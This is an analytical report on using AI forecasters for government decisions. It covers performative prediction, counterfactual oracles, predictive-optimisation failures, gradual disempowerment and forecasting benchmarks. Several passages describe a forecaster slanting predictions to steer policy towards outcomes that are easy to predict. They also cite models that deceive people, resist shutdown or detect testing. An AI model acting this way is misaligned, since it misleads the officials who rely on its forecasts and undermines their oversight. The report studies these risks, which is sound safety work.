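Honest reports lead the ministry to Plan A and give the forecaster an expected score of 0.24. If the forecaster reports the figures in the last column instead, the ministry changes nothing, waiting times stay long as predicted, and the expected score improves to 0.05. The 4% for Plan A is badly wrong, but nobody will find out because the ministry never tries the plan. A forecaster that chose its reports purely for their score would steer the ministry towards doing nothing, because the outcome of doing nothing is the easiest to predict.

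Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about the world as a whole. They write that predictable worlds are not generally good, since "live humans are harder to predict than dead ones". People would refuse to carry out a plan that looked terrible, but this gives a score-seeking system an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to the people reading the forecast. People also sometimes knowingly bring about a bad outcome that was forecast. If a trusted system predicts that a share price will fall, each holder does better by selling, and the selling makes the price fall.

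They don't assume that real models choose their reports this way. A language model's answers never influenced the historical data it learned from, so training neither rewarded it for using its influence nor taught it to ignore that influence. Nobody knows whether a model will use or ignore its influence once people act on its forecasts.

Better scoring rules can remove some of the incentive to manipulate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the usual model and constructs a simple class of rules that does not reward manipulation. Oesterheld and colleagues find that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, some rules bring the best-scoring report arbitrarily close to a forecast that is accurate once people have heard it. No rule can do this when there are three or more possible outcomes. The ministry could therefore ask whether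 the share will reach three quarters, but not which of five bands it will fall into. Even then, a gloomy forecast that discourages the surgeons and comes true would count as accurate.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An older remedy completely breaks the link between influence and reward. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a system of unlimited intelligence that will manipulate its users if it gains by doing so. Their "counterfactual oracle" gives an answer, which a random device occasionally hides from everyone. When the answer is hidden, an automatic scorer later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads the answer.

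Suppose E is the event that the answer stays hidden, I is 1 if E happens and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score. The oracle's reward is I × S. An answer that manipulates its readers gets no reward, because I is 0 whenever anyone reads it. The oracle does best by reporting the expected outcome given E, which is its honest forecast for a world where nobody sees the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a causal diagram and confirms that no path leads from the real world's state to the reward.

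If the ministry hid one answer in twenty and made forty such decisions a year, it would have to make two of them without the forecast, and the oracle would learn only from those two. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people really test the treatment when the answer is hidden. A forecast about Plan A would likewise count only if the ministry adopted Plan A without seeing the forecast. The ministry could not ask a second oracle instead, because the first might then predict what would happen after people had read the second one's answer. The scorer must also be impossible to manipulate. If it uses official statistics, the oracle will predict those statistics, including the effect of removing patients.

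Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. In their set-up, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company heading for a profit of 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then makes 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were kept hidden but not on published ones, where by this formula every profitable company beats its forecast by 30%.

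A forecast of what would happen if nobody read it is useful as a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating prophecies. If the oracle forecasts that a hospital will run out of beds in January, the ministry can open more beds to prevent the shortage. But if the ministry is choosing between two plans that depend on staff morale, this kind of forecast may rank them in the wrong order, because reading it could change morale.

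Hubinger and colleagues doubt that hiding one system's answers is enough, because other AI systems may predict what the hidden answer would have been and act on that. They conclude that a safe predictor would have to predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI. This might work for some kinds of research, but a forecast of hospital waits in 2028 that left out AI would describe different conditions from those the health service will actually face.

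Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", limits the system to a short list of harmless answers, such as "yes" and "no". This stops the system from persuading officials through argument. It does little to protect a ministry that must follow the forecast, since a one-word answer is enough to pick the wrong plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the worst questions for this design are those where giving an answer makes it come true.

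### A predictor with no stake in the result

The oracle designs try to contain a self-interested system, but the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build one that has no interests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts, one that generates theories to explain data and one that answers questions with probabilities based on those theories. It could forecast what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect. Bengio and his colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computing brings the system closer to that solution.

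In July 2026, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned the idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which requires two changes to ordinary training. The first is that developers label the data so that "the hospital reported that 76% of patients started on time" is a different statement from "76% of patients started on time". The system observes that the hospital reported the figure and has to estimate the probability that the figure is true. The ministry needs that estimate to catch the removals.

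The other change is "consequence-invariance", which means that nothing in training may reward the predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Developers also cannot choose between versions of the system by how well their forecasts turned out in use. To learn from those results, developers must record them as data and train a new system from a fixed dataset.

The central result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors, before any training, among all those that fit the training objective equally well. Let C be the largest factor by which training can accidentally multiply this share. The chance is then at most C × R. With invented values of one in a million for R and 100 for C, it would be at most one in 10,000. The case for small values is theoretical. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious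 harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that few predictors would produce the right combination by chance.

Bengio and colleagues' argument covers harms that need many false forecasts or very large errors, so it fits a plot to seize power better than it fits the choice between Plan A and Plan B. One modest error that moves Plan A from 50% to 62% is enough to put it ahead of Plan B at 55%. They also leave out honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and larger systems built around the predictor, which would include a government's rule for turning forecasts into policy. They admit that the problem of unreported knowledge is only partly solved, because the predictor might represent things that it cannot put into words.

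The design is also unfinished, as the labelling step has a list of requirements but no completed algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio co-leads, describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them.

### How far today's forecasters fit

The frontier models behind most of today's forecasters were trained first to imitate human writing and then on people's ratings of their answers. Bengio and colleagues identify both steps as sources of unintended goals, since imitation can copy human drives and training on ratings rewards whatever pleases the rater. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model still works as a pure predictor after being trained on ratings. Ratings matter most for forecasts about distant years, because there are no outcomes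 to train on yet and developers may have to reward whatever experts find convincing.

Some developers train models on outcomes instead. This is fairly safe if the questions are about past events that the model could not affect, but less safe if they are about policies that the model's own forecasts helped to choose. AI trading systems raise the same problem, because an operator who keeps the profitable ones and retires the rest is selecting them by what happened after they acted.

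The need for aligned forecasters conflicts with giving more weight to those with better records. If those records include forecasts that influenced a government's own decisions, the government is also selecting for forecasters that steer events towards what they predicted. It could avoid this by scoring them only on questions their forecasts can't affect, such as foreign elections or rainfall, but then it would learn less about how well they predict the results of hospital reforms.

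However, nobody appears to have caught an AI forecaster slanting a policy forecast to influence the outcome. A typical system answers one question and stops, without learning the result. Despite their warnings, Hubinger and colleagues call predictors the easiest case they know of for getting a system to adopt the goal its developers intended, because accurate prediction is a simple goal.

Ordinary error, meanwhile, is certain. If the ministry's two forecasts each had an independent error of about ten points, there would be roughly a one-in-six chance that Plan B was better, despite Plan A's fourteen-point lead. FutureSearch's inconsistent forecasts for Intuit show that such errors occur in practice. For a ministry that treats forecasts as one input among several, ordinary error is the larger danger.

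But the lack of caught cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single slanted forecast looks exactly like an ordinary mistake. On questions with about even odds, it would take about 1,100 results to tell a constant slant of three percentage points from chance. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which general models deceived people or resisted shutdown, and some models recognise when someone is testing them. Forecasters run on the same kind of model. Random errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, but a slant always favours the same side, so it becomes the more serious problem as a government hands over more decisions, especially if AI also writes the options.

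Taken literally, the condition rules out AI futarchy for now, because no developer can yet show that a forecaster is aligned. It still allows charities and companies to try the method on decisions they can reverse.

### Better forecasts also make better plans

Even a forecaster shown to be aligned could make other AI systems more dangerous. An AI agent, a system that pursues goals by taking actions, has to predict what each action would lead to, so better forecasting makes it a better planner. This is useful if the agent has sensible goals and respects the limits people set, but a misaligned agent would also get better at reaching goals that nobody gave it. Some supporters of AI forecasting for governments share this worry and think it is an open question whether developers should speed up the technology at all.

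They also see a protective use. Suppose a thousand people are each considering a project that carries a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction. If the risks are independent and everyone goes ahead, the chance of extinction is about 63%. A forecaster that detected this could refuse to help and try to talk the user out of the project. But a system that tries to persuade people is no longer a disinterested forecaster. Bengio and colleagues instead put the refusal in a separate program that people can inspect. The program gets the predictor's estimate of how likely an answer is to cause harm and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

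The same predictor could just as easily help an agent choose its next move. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using it as part of an agentic system. If a government opened its forecaster to the public so that citizens could check the case for Plan A, people building such agents could use it too.

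## The view that forecasts should inform decisions but not make them

Some people would not let an AI forecaster decide policy even if developers had shown it to be accurate and aligned. They would let the health minister read the forecasts for Plan A and Plan B, but she would choose between the plans.

People who hold this view give two main reasons. The first is that governments and companies have already based decisions on predictions, often with poor results. The second is that institutions may lose some of their reason to serve people once they no longer need human judgement. The evidence for the first comes from real systems, though much simpler ones than today's AI forecasters, while the second is almost entirely theoretical.

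### When the best prediction becomes the rule

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict what individual people will do, or what will happen to them, and making decisions about them based on those predictions. A college does this if it admits the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. Setting a minimum test score doesn't count, nor does training a model to copy admissions officers' past decisions.

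The method appeals to policymakers because they no longer have to argue about the rule. Whatever predicts the outcome best becomes the rule, which Wang and colleagues say "seems to remove politics from policymaking". Their example is the fictional state of West Dakota, which replaces its minimum driving age with a prediction of each applicant's accident risk. Accidents fall at first. But wealth and neighbourhood predict accidents, so families move to richer areas to get their children licences. Teenagers who pass believe they are safe drivers and take more risks, which cancels the early gains.

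Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 likely examples of predictive optimisation and studied eight of them closely, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring, lending and life insurance. They raise seven objections and find evidence for each one in all eight systems. In more than half of the 56 combinations of objection and system, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial, which they blame on company secrecy and a lack of research.

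### Seven objections

An accurate prediction may not show what to do. Suppose a model correctly gives two students the same high risk of dropping out, one because he is failing his courses and the other because her family is moving to another city. Extra teaching might keep him in school but would not help her. Decisions can also change the outcome being predicted. If a court sets high bail because a defendant looks risky, the bail can make him more likely to reoffend.

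Some economists reply that many decisions need only a forecast. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella just needs to know if it will rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues found no policy problem this simple. The flood payments in Bangladesh come close, but the agencies still needed to know that cash helps people escape a flood.

The system may also predict the wrong thing. The health company Optum wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical needs, but its tool predicted their healthcare costs. People who have trouble getting care have lower costs, however ill they are.

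Predictions often get worse when people use a system somewhere new. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps American courts decide whom to hold before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so courts there detain too many people. Suppose one defendant in ten reoffends violently in the original data, and the tool gives a man a 20% risk. In a town where one defendant in a hundred reoffends violently, the same facts about him imply a risk of about 2%.

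Some events are hard for anyone to predict. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, had access to 137 facts about each person. A simple formula that used two of them did nearly as well, and so did people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Epic, a software company, sold hundreds of American hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic claimed that if the tool compared a patient who went on to develop sepsis with one who did not, it would rank the first as higher risk 76% to 83% of the time. A 2021 study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

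Errors can also affect some groups more than others, and better data can't always prevent this. Suppose a tool labels defendants as high or low risk, and the labels are equally accurate for two groups of 100 people. In each group, half of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do a tenth of those labelled low risk.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 60 | 20 |
| People who do not reoffend | 66 | 82 |
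| Of these, labelled high risk | 30 (45%) | 10 (12%) |

Among people who would not have reoffended, 45% of those in Group 1 get the high-risk label, compared with 12% in Group 2. A calibrated tool cannot avoid this gap, because reoffending is more common in Group 1. A court could equalise the two rates, but then the same label would indicate a different chance of reoffending in each group. Somebody has to choose between these two kinds of fairness, and Wang and colleagues complain that developers rarely explain their choice.

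To challenge wrong decisions, people also need an explanation, access to the data about them, and an official who can correct mistakes. Providing these takes up the staff time that automation was supposed to save. In the Netherlands, an algorithm that searched for benefit fraud led the authorities to wrongly accuse about 30,000 parents, in many cases because of incorrect data. The parents had no effective way to appeal, and the scandal brought down the government in 2021.

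Finally, people change their behaviour to get a better score. American transplant officials considered giving kidneys to the patients who would live longest after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have ranked higher, so people with kidney disease would have had less reason to look after themselves. The proposal failed partly for this reason.

Wang and colleagues say that their analysis applies less strongly when an official treats a score as one factor among several. But a misleading risk score may still sway a judge who treats it only as advice. Wang and colleagues would therefore require developers to answer all seven objections before anyone used their system. As alternatives, they suggest simple published rules and, where nobody can predict success well, a lottery among qualified candidates.

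### Wisconsin's warnings about school dropouts

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8 to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time, and labels the pupil as low, moderate or high risk. The state advises schools to help high-risk pupils first but does not require it, so people already make all the decisions.

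In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the state's Dropout Early Warning System with nearly ten years of data. Its risk labels sorted pupils well. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils.

The predicted chances of graduating on time were too low, especially for white pupils. Among pupils whose actual chance was 80%, white pupils got a score of about 35% and other pupils about 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring pupils first would have helped white pupils before others at the same risk.

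To test whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores were just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils were nearly identical apart from the label, so any difference in their later results probably came from how schools responded to it. Among 1,888 such pupils, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have had no effect.

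A gain of five points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The comparison would also miss any benefit that moderate-risk and high-risk pupils shared. The system may therefore have worked, but after almost a decade nobody could show that it had.

Individual predictions also added very little. Data on schools and districts alone would have identified pupils in equal need of help, partly because five schools accounted for a tenth of the state's dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that warnings about whole schools or districts would be equally reliable and "much more actionable". The main difficulty was improving the schools these pupils attended, and more accurate individual scores did not help with that.

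Wisconsin kept people in charge of every decision, and the benefit is still uncertain. This is a problem for the view that forecasts should only advise.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair fraud detector

Amsterdam knew about the earlier Dutch scandals and tried to avoid repeating them. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to send to investigators. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. It estimated what an investigation would find rather than forecasting a future event. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

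In the first test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. After the developers changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases, it wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at the same rate.

The city then tried the system on real applications. Some biases remained, including one against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the city abandoned the system. Lighthouse Reports, which investigated the project with two other news organisations, calls the pilot a failure. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, an official Dutch record of the system, lists its end date as September 2023.

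In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates had asked the city to stop, arguing that the system was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Simple arithmetic supports their argument. If 30 of 1,000 applications were fraudulent, a tool that caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would flag 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so about four in five of the people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

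Hilde Weerts, a Dutch researcher, argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that completely preventing discrimination in algorithms is almost impossible. She suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud. A model that only selects whom to investigate can't help with that.

### Zillow's offers for houses

The American property website Zillow used forecasts more directly to decide how to spend its money. It forecast what a house would sell for in a few months, used the forecast to set its offer, and planned to resell the house at a profit. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It reduced the stated value of the houses it owned by about $304 million because it had paid more than it now expected to get for them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far less predictable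 than the company had expected.

A buyer in Zillow's position can lose money even if its forecasts are right on average. Suppose half of its offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low. Owners who know what their houses are worth accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the company overpays for every house it buys. It isn't clear how much of Zillow's loss came from overpaying in this way, but the example shows that forecasts can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions.

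### Are human decisions any better?

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese argues that algorithms in government should be compared with the human officials they replace. In his view, those officials often do worse, so a flawed system may still be an improvement.

The Amsterdam case gives him some support. The city investigated applications when a caseworker was suspicious, and more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. Caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a bias in the opposite direction from that of the first version of Smart Check. The city discovered this only because it was collecting data to train the model. Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well at predicting outcomes.

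Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, expensive and biased. But they point out that simple rules often predict about as well as complex models, so a government that distrusts its officials' hunches doesn't need machine learning. They also value the arguments officials have while making decisions, because these let an institution reconsider what counts as fair, whereas a model applies one definition of fairness to everyone until somebody changes it.

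A biased model affects every applicant in the city, whereas a biased caseworker affects only her own cases, and a colleague may have the opposite bias. A model is easier to test and correct than a hundred caseworkers, but Amsterdam's was still biased after the city tested and corrected it.

For narrow decisions that officials make thousands of times, the comparison does favour a simple, well-tested formula over unaided judgement. It's much less clear what this implies for choices between policies. The Wisconsin, Amsterdam and Zillow systems were statistical models of individual people or house prices. A general AI forecaster that compares Plan A with Plan B differs from them in some ways that help and others that hurt.

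One advantage is that the ministry would ask what happens under each plan. Wisconsin's system predicted which students would drop out, but not what tutoring or a better school would change. Totals are also easier to predict than individual lives. If 100,000 patients each had an independent 75% chance of starting treatment on time, the overall share would almost always fall within 0.3 percentage points of 75%. In practice, a strike or an epidemic would affect all of them together, so the uncertainty would be far larger.

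On the other hand, the ministry would have far fewer past cases to learn from. Perdomo and colleagues could check the Wisconsin scores against the results of about 215,000 pupils. A health ministry might find a few dozen comparable waiting-list schemes, most of them in other countries or from years ago. Gaming would also remain a problem, because hospitals can react to a target just as patients and job applicants do. A patient who suffered under Plan A would have no obvious way to appeal against a forecast of 62%.

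### Why governments might stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to worry about replacing human judgement with AI, one that would hold even if all these technical problems disappeared and every forecast were honest.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote, go on strike or choose what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reasons to educate them, keep them healthy and consider what they want. The researchers suspect this dependence may matter even more than elections, and think people underestimate it because no society has ever been without it.

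Their closest real example is the "rentier state", a country that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Its government depends less on taxes and can use the oil money to keep the army and powerful families loyal, so it has less need to listen to everyone else.

AI could make governments everywhere less dependent on their people. If it did most of the paid work, governments would get more of their revenue from AI profits and less from wages. If it also did the work of officials, police and soldiers, governments would need fewer people who might refuse an order or make an exception for a hard case. A health ministry that followed forecasts automatically would have less need for staff who understood hospitals and less reason to ask surgeons or patients about its plans.

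Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to respond more effectively to bad incentives that already exist. If ministers get credit for a better waiting-time figure whether or not patients are treated, a good forecaster will help them find the easiest way to improve the figure. This can happen without anyone lying or any AI system disobeying its instructions.

The problems could then spread from one part of society to another. Companies that grew rich from AI could use the money to influence laws and public opinion. A government might respond to lost wages by paying everyone an income, but people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Eventually, people might be unable to control resources, influence decisions or even meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

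A ministry that let forecasts choose between Plan A and Plan B would still rely on taxpayers, nurses and surgeons. Its dependence on people would fall sharply only if AI also took over much of their work.

The argument doesn't clearly favour advisory forecasts either. Kulveit and colleagues worry about politicians who keep the formal power to decide but look to AI for advice on which laws to pass. They also recommend investing in forecasting tools, including conditional prediction markets, to help people anticipate the future and steer it. Their main concern is whether people still have real influence, which people could lose even if their government treated every forecast as advice.

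### Replies to the argument about power

Supporters of AI futarchy can reply that their system would give voters more power. At present a party can promise shorter waits and then do little about them. Under Hanson's rule, politicians could not quietly ignore the welfare measure. This would be a gain if the measure were good and governments obeyed the rule. But they would obey it only while those in power had a reason to, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that this reason could disappear. They describe countries where people still vote but have little effect on major decisions.

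Another reply is that governments already look after people whose work they don't need. Retired people receive pensions and expensive medical care, and Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues. Laws, habits and concern for others evidently have some effect. But neither example fully answers the argument. Pensioners live among workers who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax. Nobody can test the claim directly, because no country has yet run without human labour.

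Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice what was happening and stop it, because each step would look attractive to whoever took it. A company that kept people in charge could lose business to one that let AI decide faster, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. They also doubt that healthy institutions would rescue failing ones. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes to smoking.

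The same pressure could undermine a rule that keeps forecasts advisory. Suppose a health ministry picks the better of two plans 55% of the time on its own, and would do so 65% of the time by following the forecasts. If ministers insist on their own judgement, they will pick the better plan ten fewer times in every hundred decisions. Some patients would wait longer, and newspapers would report their cases. Kulveit and colleagues expect most limits on AI's influence to be temporary, because the more people lose by keeping a limit, the stronger their incentive to get round it.

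Such limits could still give a government time to learn how reliable the forecasts are, and a government that kept its own experts could take back a decision if the forecaster started to fail. But the disadvantages of the advisory rule would grow as forecasts improved, and its supporters need to explain why it would still be worth keeping.

### Stopping at the point of decision

Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security who now teaches at Harvard, approaches the question from disaster management. At a conference in June 2026, she said she wanted predictions to take her up to the point of decision, followed by "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility before deployment decisions are made" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). The school's report compares her position with the case for human control of autonomous weapons.

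Kayyem also said that success in a disaster means reducing the harm, so 4,000 deaths are better than 100,000. By that standard, a human decision can make the response less successful if it takes so long that more people die.

The UN's fund released the Bangladesh flood money too fast for anyone to reconsider, but the scheme can still satisfy her condition if people can exercise their judgement in advance. The people who agreed its terms before the flood season knew what they were approving. By contrast, a ministry that promised to adopt whichever hospital plan got the higher forecast, including plans nobody had written yet, would be approving a procedure without having judged the plans.

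A binding rule would also make responsibility harder to assign. If the minister reads the forecasts, chooses Plan A and it fails, she has to defend her choice in parliament, but if the rule required Plan A, she can blame the rule, the people who wrote it or the company that supplied the forecaster. Requiring her signature would help only if she really considered the alternatives, and officials who review a machine's advice don't always do that.

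## Whether AI forecasts are accurate on the questions governments face

A minister who signs off a forecast, or explains to parliament why she ignored one, needs to know how often such forecasts are right. In forecasting contests about events a few months away, the best AI systems now do about as well as very good human forecasters. It is much less certain that they would do as well when a government is choosing between Plan A and Plan B, because few contest questions resemble that choice.

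### Contests against people

Metaculus runs the cleanest comparison of AI bots with professional forecasters, a tournament series called FutureEval. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's answers, taking the median for yes-or-no questions.

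The score compares the probabilities that the bot team and the professional team gave to the outcome that occurred. On a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table converts each score into percentages.

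| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' equivalent probability where the professionals gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 65.5% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

The gap showed no clear trend until mid-2025, when it was widest. By spring 2026 it had almost closed. In February 2026, Metaculus projected that AI models given a standard prompt would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

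*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the summer gap between the professional and bot teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove they were equal, because the figures imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, and the true gap could be as much as about six points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

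These were the best of 274 bots, and most were much worse. In the spring, Metaculus entered its own bots, which gave ordinary models a news summary and a standard prompt. None reached the top ten, and only one reached the top twenty. A ministry that puts its question to a general chatbot should expect less accuracy than the headline result suggests. However, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

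AI forecasters did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people and bots entered. On 5 September 2026 they came first, second and fifth. One man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would spread beyond the passengers of one ship.

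The Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because its human entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Its scoring also favours bots, which can update their forecasts at any hour, because it gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the right answer for the longest. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches but thinks AI has an enormous advantage in research. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A similar system could read every evaluation of a waiting-list scheme in any language, which few ministries have the staff to do.

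### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench produced a similar result using a different method. Each round has 500 questions, half generated automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices, and half taken from prediction platforms. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. On the questions from prediction platforms, which more often concern one-off events, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

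The institute, which runs ForecastBench, says the results are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It also says its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that extrapolation. Good Judgment sells human superforecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its criticisms are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, while developers have kept improving the AI systems. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised trials have found that teams do better than individuals. Some of the supposedly harder questions were quite simple, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup.

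The complaint about the date largely does not apply to FutureEval, because its professionals forecast at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment itself cited Metaculus as evidence that professionals were winning every contest "by a large margin". That was fair for most earlier contests, but the margin was no longer large in the spring and summer results, which came out later. The complaint about teamwork is harder to dismiss, since a ministry's realistic alternative to an AI forecaster is a group of experts who discuss the question. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but Good Judgment warns that it will have the same main flaw if it is like the last one.

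### Forecasts that start from a market price

ForecastBench also gives entrants a large hint on questions from prediction platforms by including the platform's own price from ten days before the forecasts are due. An entrant could copy that price as its forecast. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (August 2026) measured how much the entrants' forecasts improved on the price. Of 527 entrants, 442 did significantly worse than if they had copied the price. None did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because some of several hundred entrants will look good by luck. About 90 entrants might have had no real advantage or disadvantage against the price. Chance alone would make about two of those look better than the price, and two did before the correction.

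The two best entrants were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median. Dominus thinks they deserve a closer look because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Tested on their own, they beat the price with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. However, the superforecasters also had access to the price, and only 57 of their questions from prediction platforms have resolved. The two entrants may have real skill beyond the price, though the margin is small, and they may be about equally good.

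This matters to a health ministry because there is no betting market on Plan A, so a model would have no market price to use. ForecastBench ran its own basic models with and without the market price, and the table shows their scores on the index, where always answering 50% earns 50.

| Forecast on questions from prediction platforms | Index |
|---|---|
| Basic models without the price | 51.5 |
| Basic models with the price | 68.1 |
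| The price itself, copied unchanged | 70.93 |

Without a market price, these models did little better than someone who always answered 50%. But they lacked the search tools that a commercial forecaster has, so a system that a ministry would buy would probably do better. Nobody has published the same paired comparison for the leading systems. About half of the questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which means traders already considered them nearly settled. Ministries seldom need help with a choice when the result is that obvious.

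The Financial Times tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment's summary, the system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices to do so, which suggests that it would have had less information to work with if there had been no market. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 meeting, when they put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s, but one meeting proves little.

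Trading profits are the best evidence that AI forecasting systems do more than copy market prices, because nobody makes money by agreeing with the price. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi gained 6% in about three months, and that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The larger gain could be luck. It equals almost sixteen doublings, and someone who bet everything on each of sixteen fair coin tosses would have a one in 65,536 chance of winning them all. If a million people tried it, about fifteen would succeed. News reports cover the winners, so a complete trading record from every AI forecasting company would be much better evidence.

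### Questions that take years

In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells its bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for an event three months away. It suits the ministry's question less well, because the ministry adopts Plan A to change the status quo and needs to know what will happen two years later.

Suppose the share of patients who start treatment on time typically moves by 1.5 percentage points in a quarter, and each movement is independent of the last. A plan that added four points at once would stand out in the next quarter's figures. Over eight quarters, though, the typical drift is 1.5 × √8, or about 4.2 points, which is about as large as the plan's effect. Even a forecaster who knew exactly what the plan would add could not predict the share at that point with much confidence. Ranking two plans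 could be easier than forecasting the result of either, because much of the drift would affect both.

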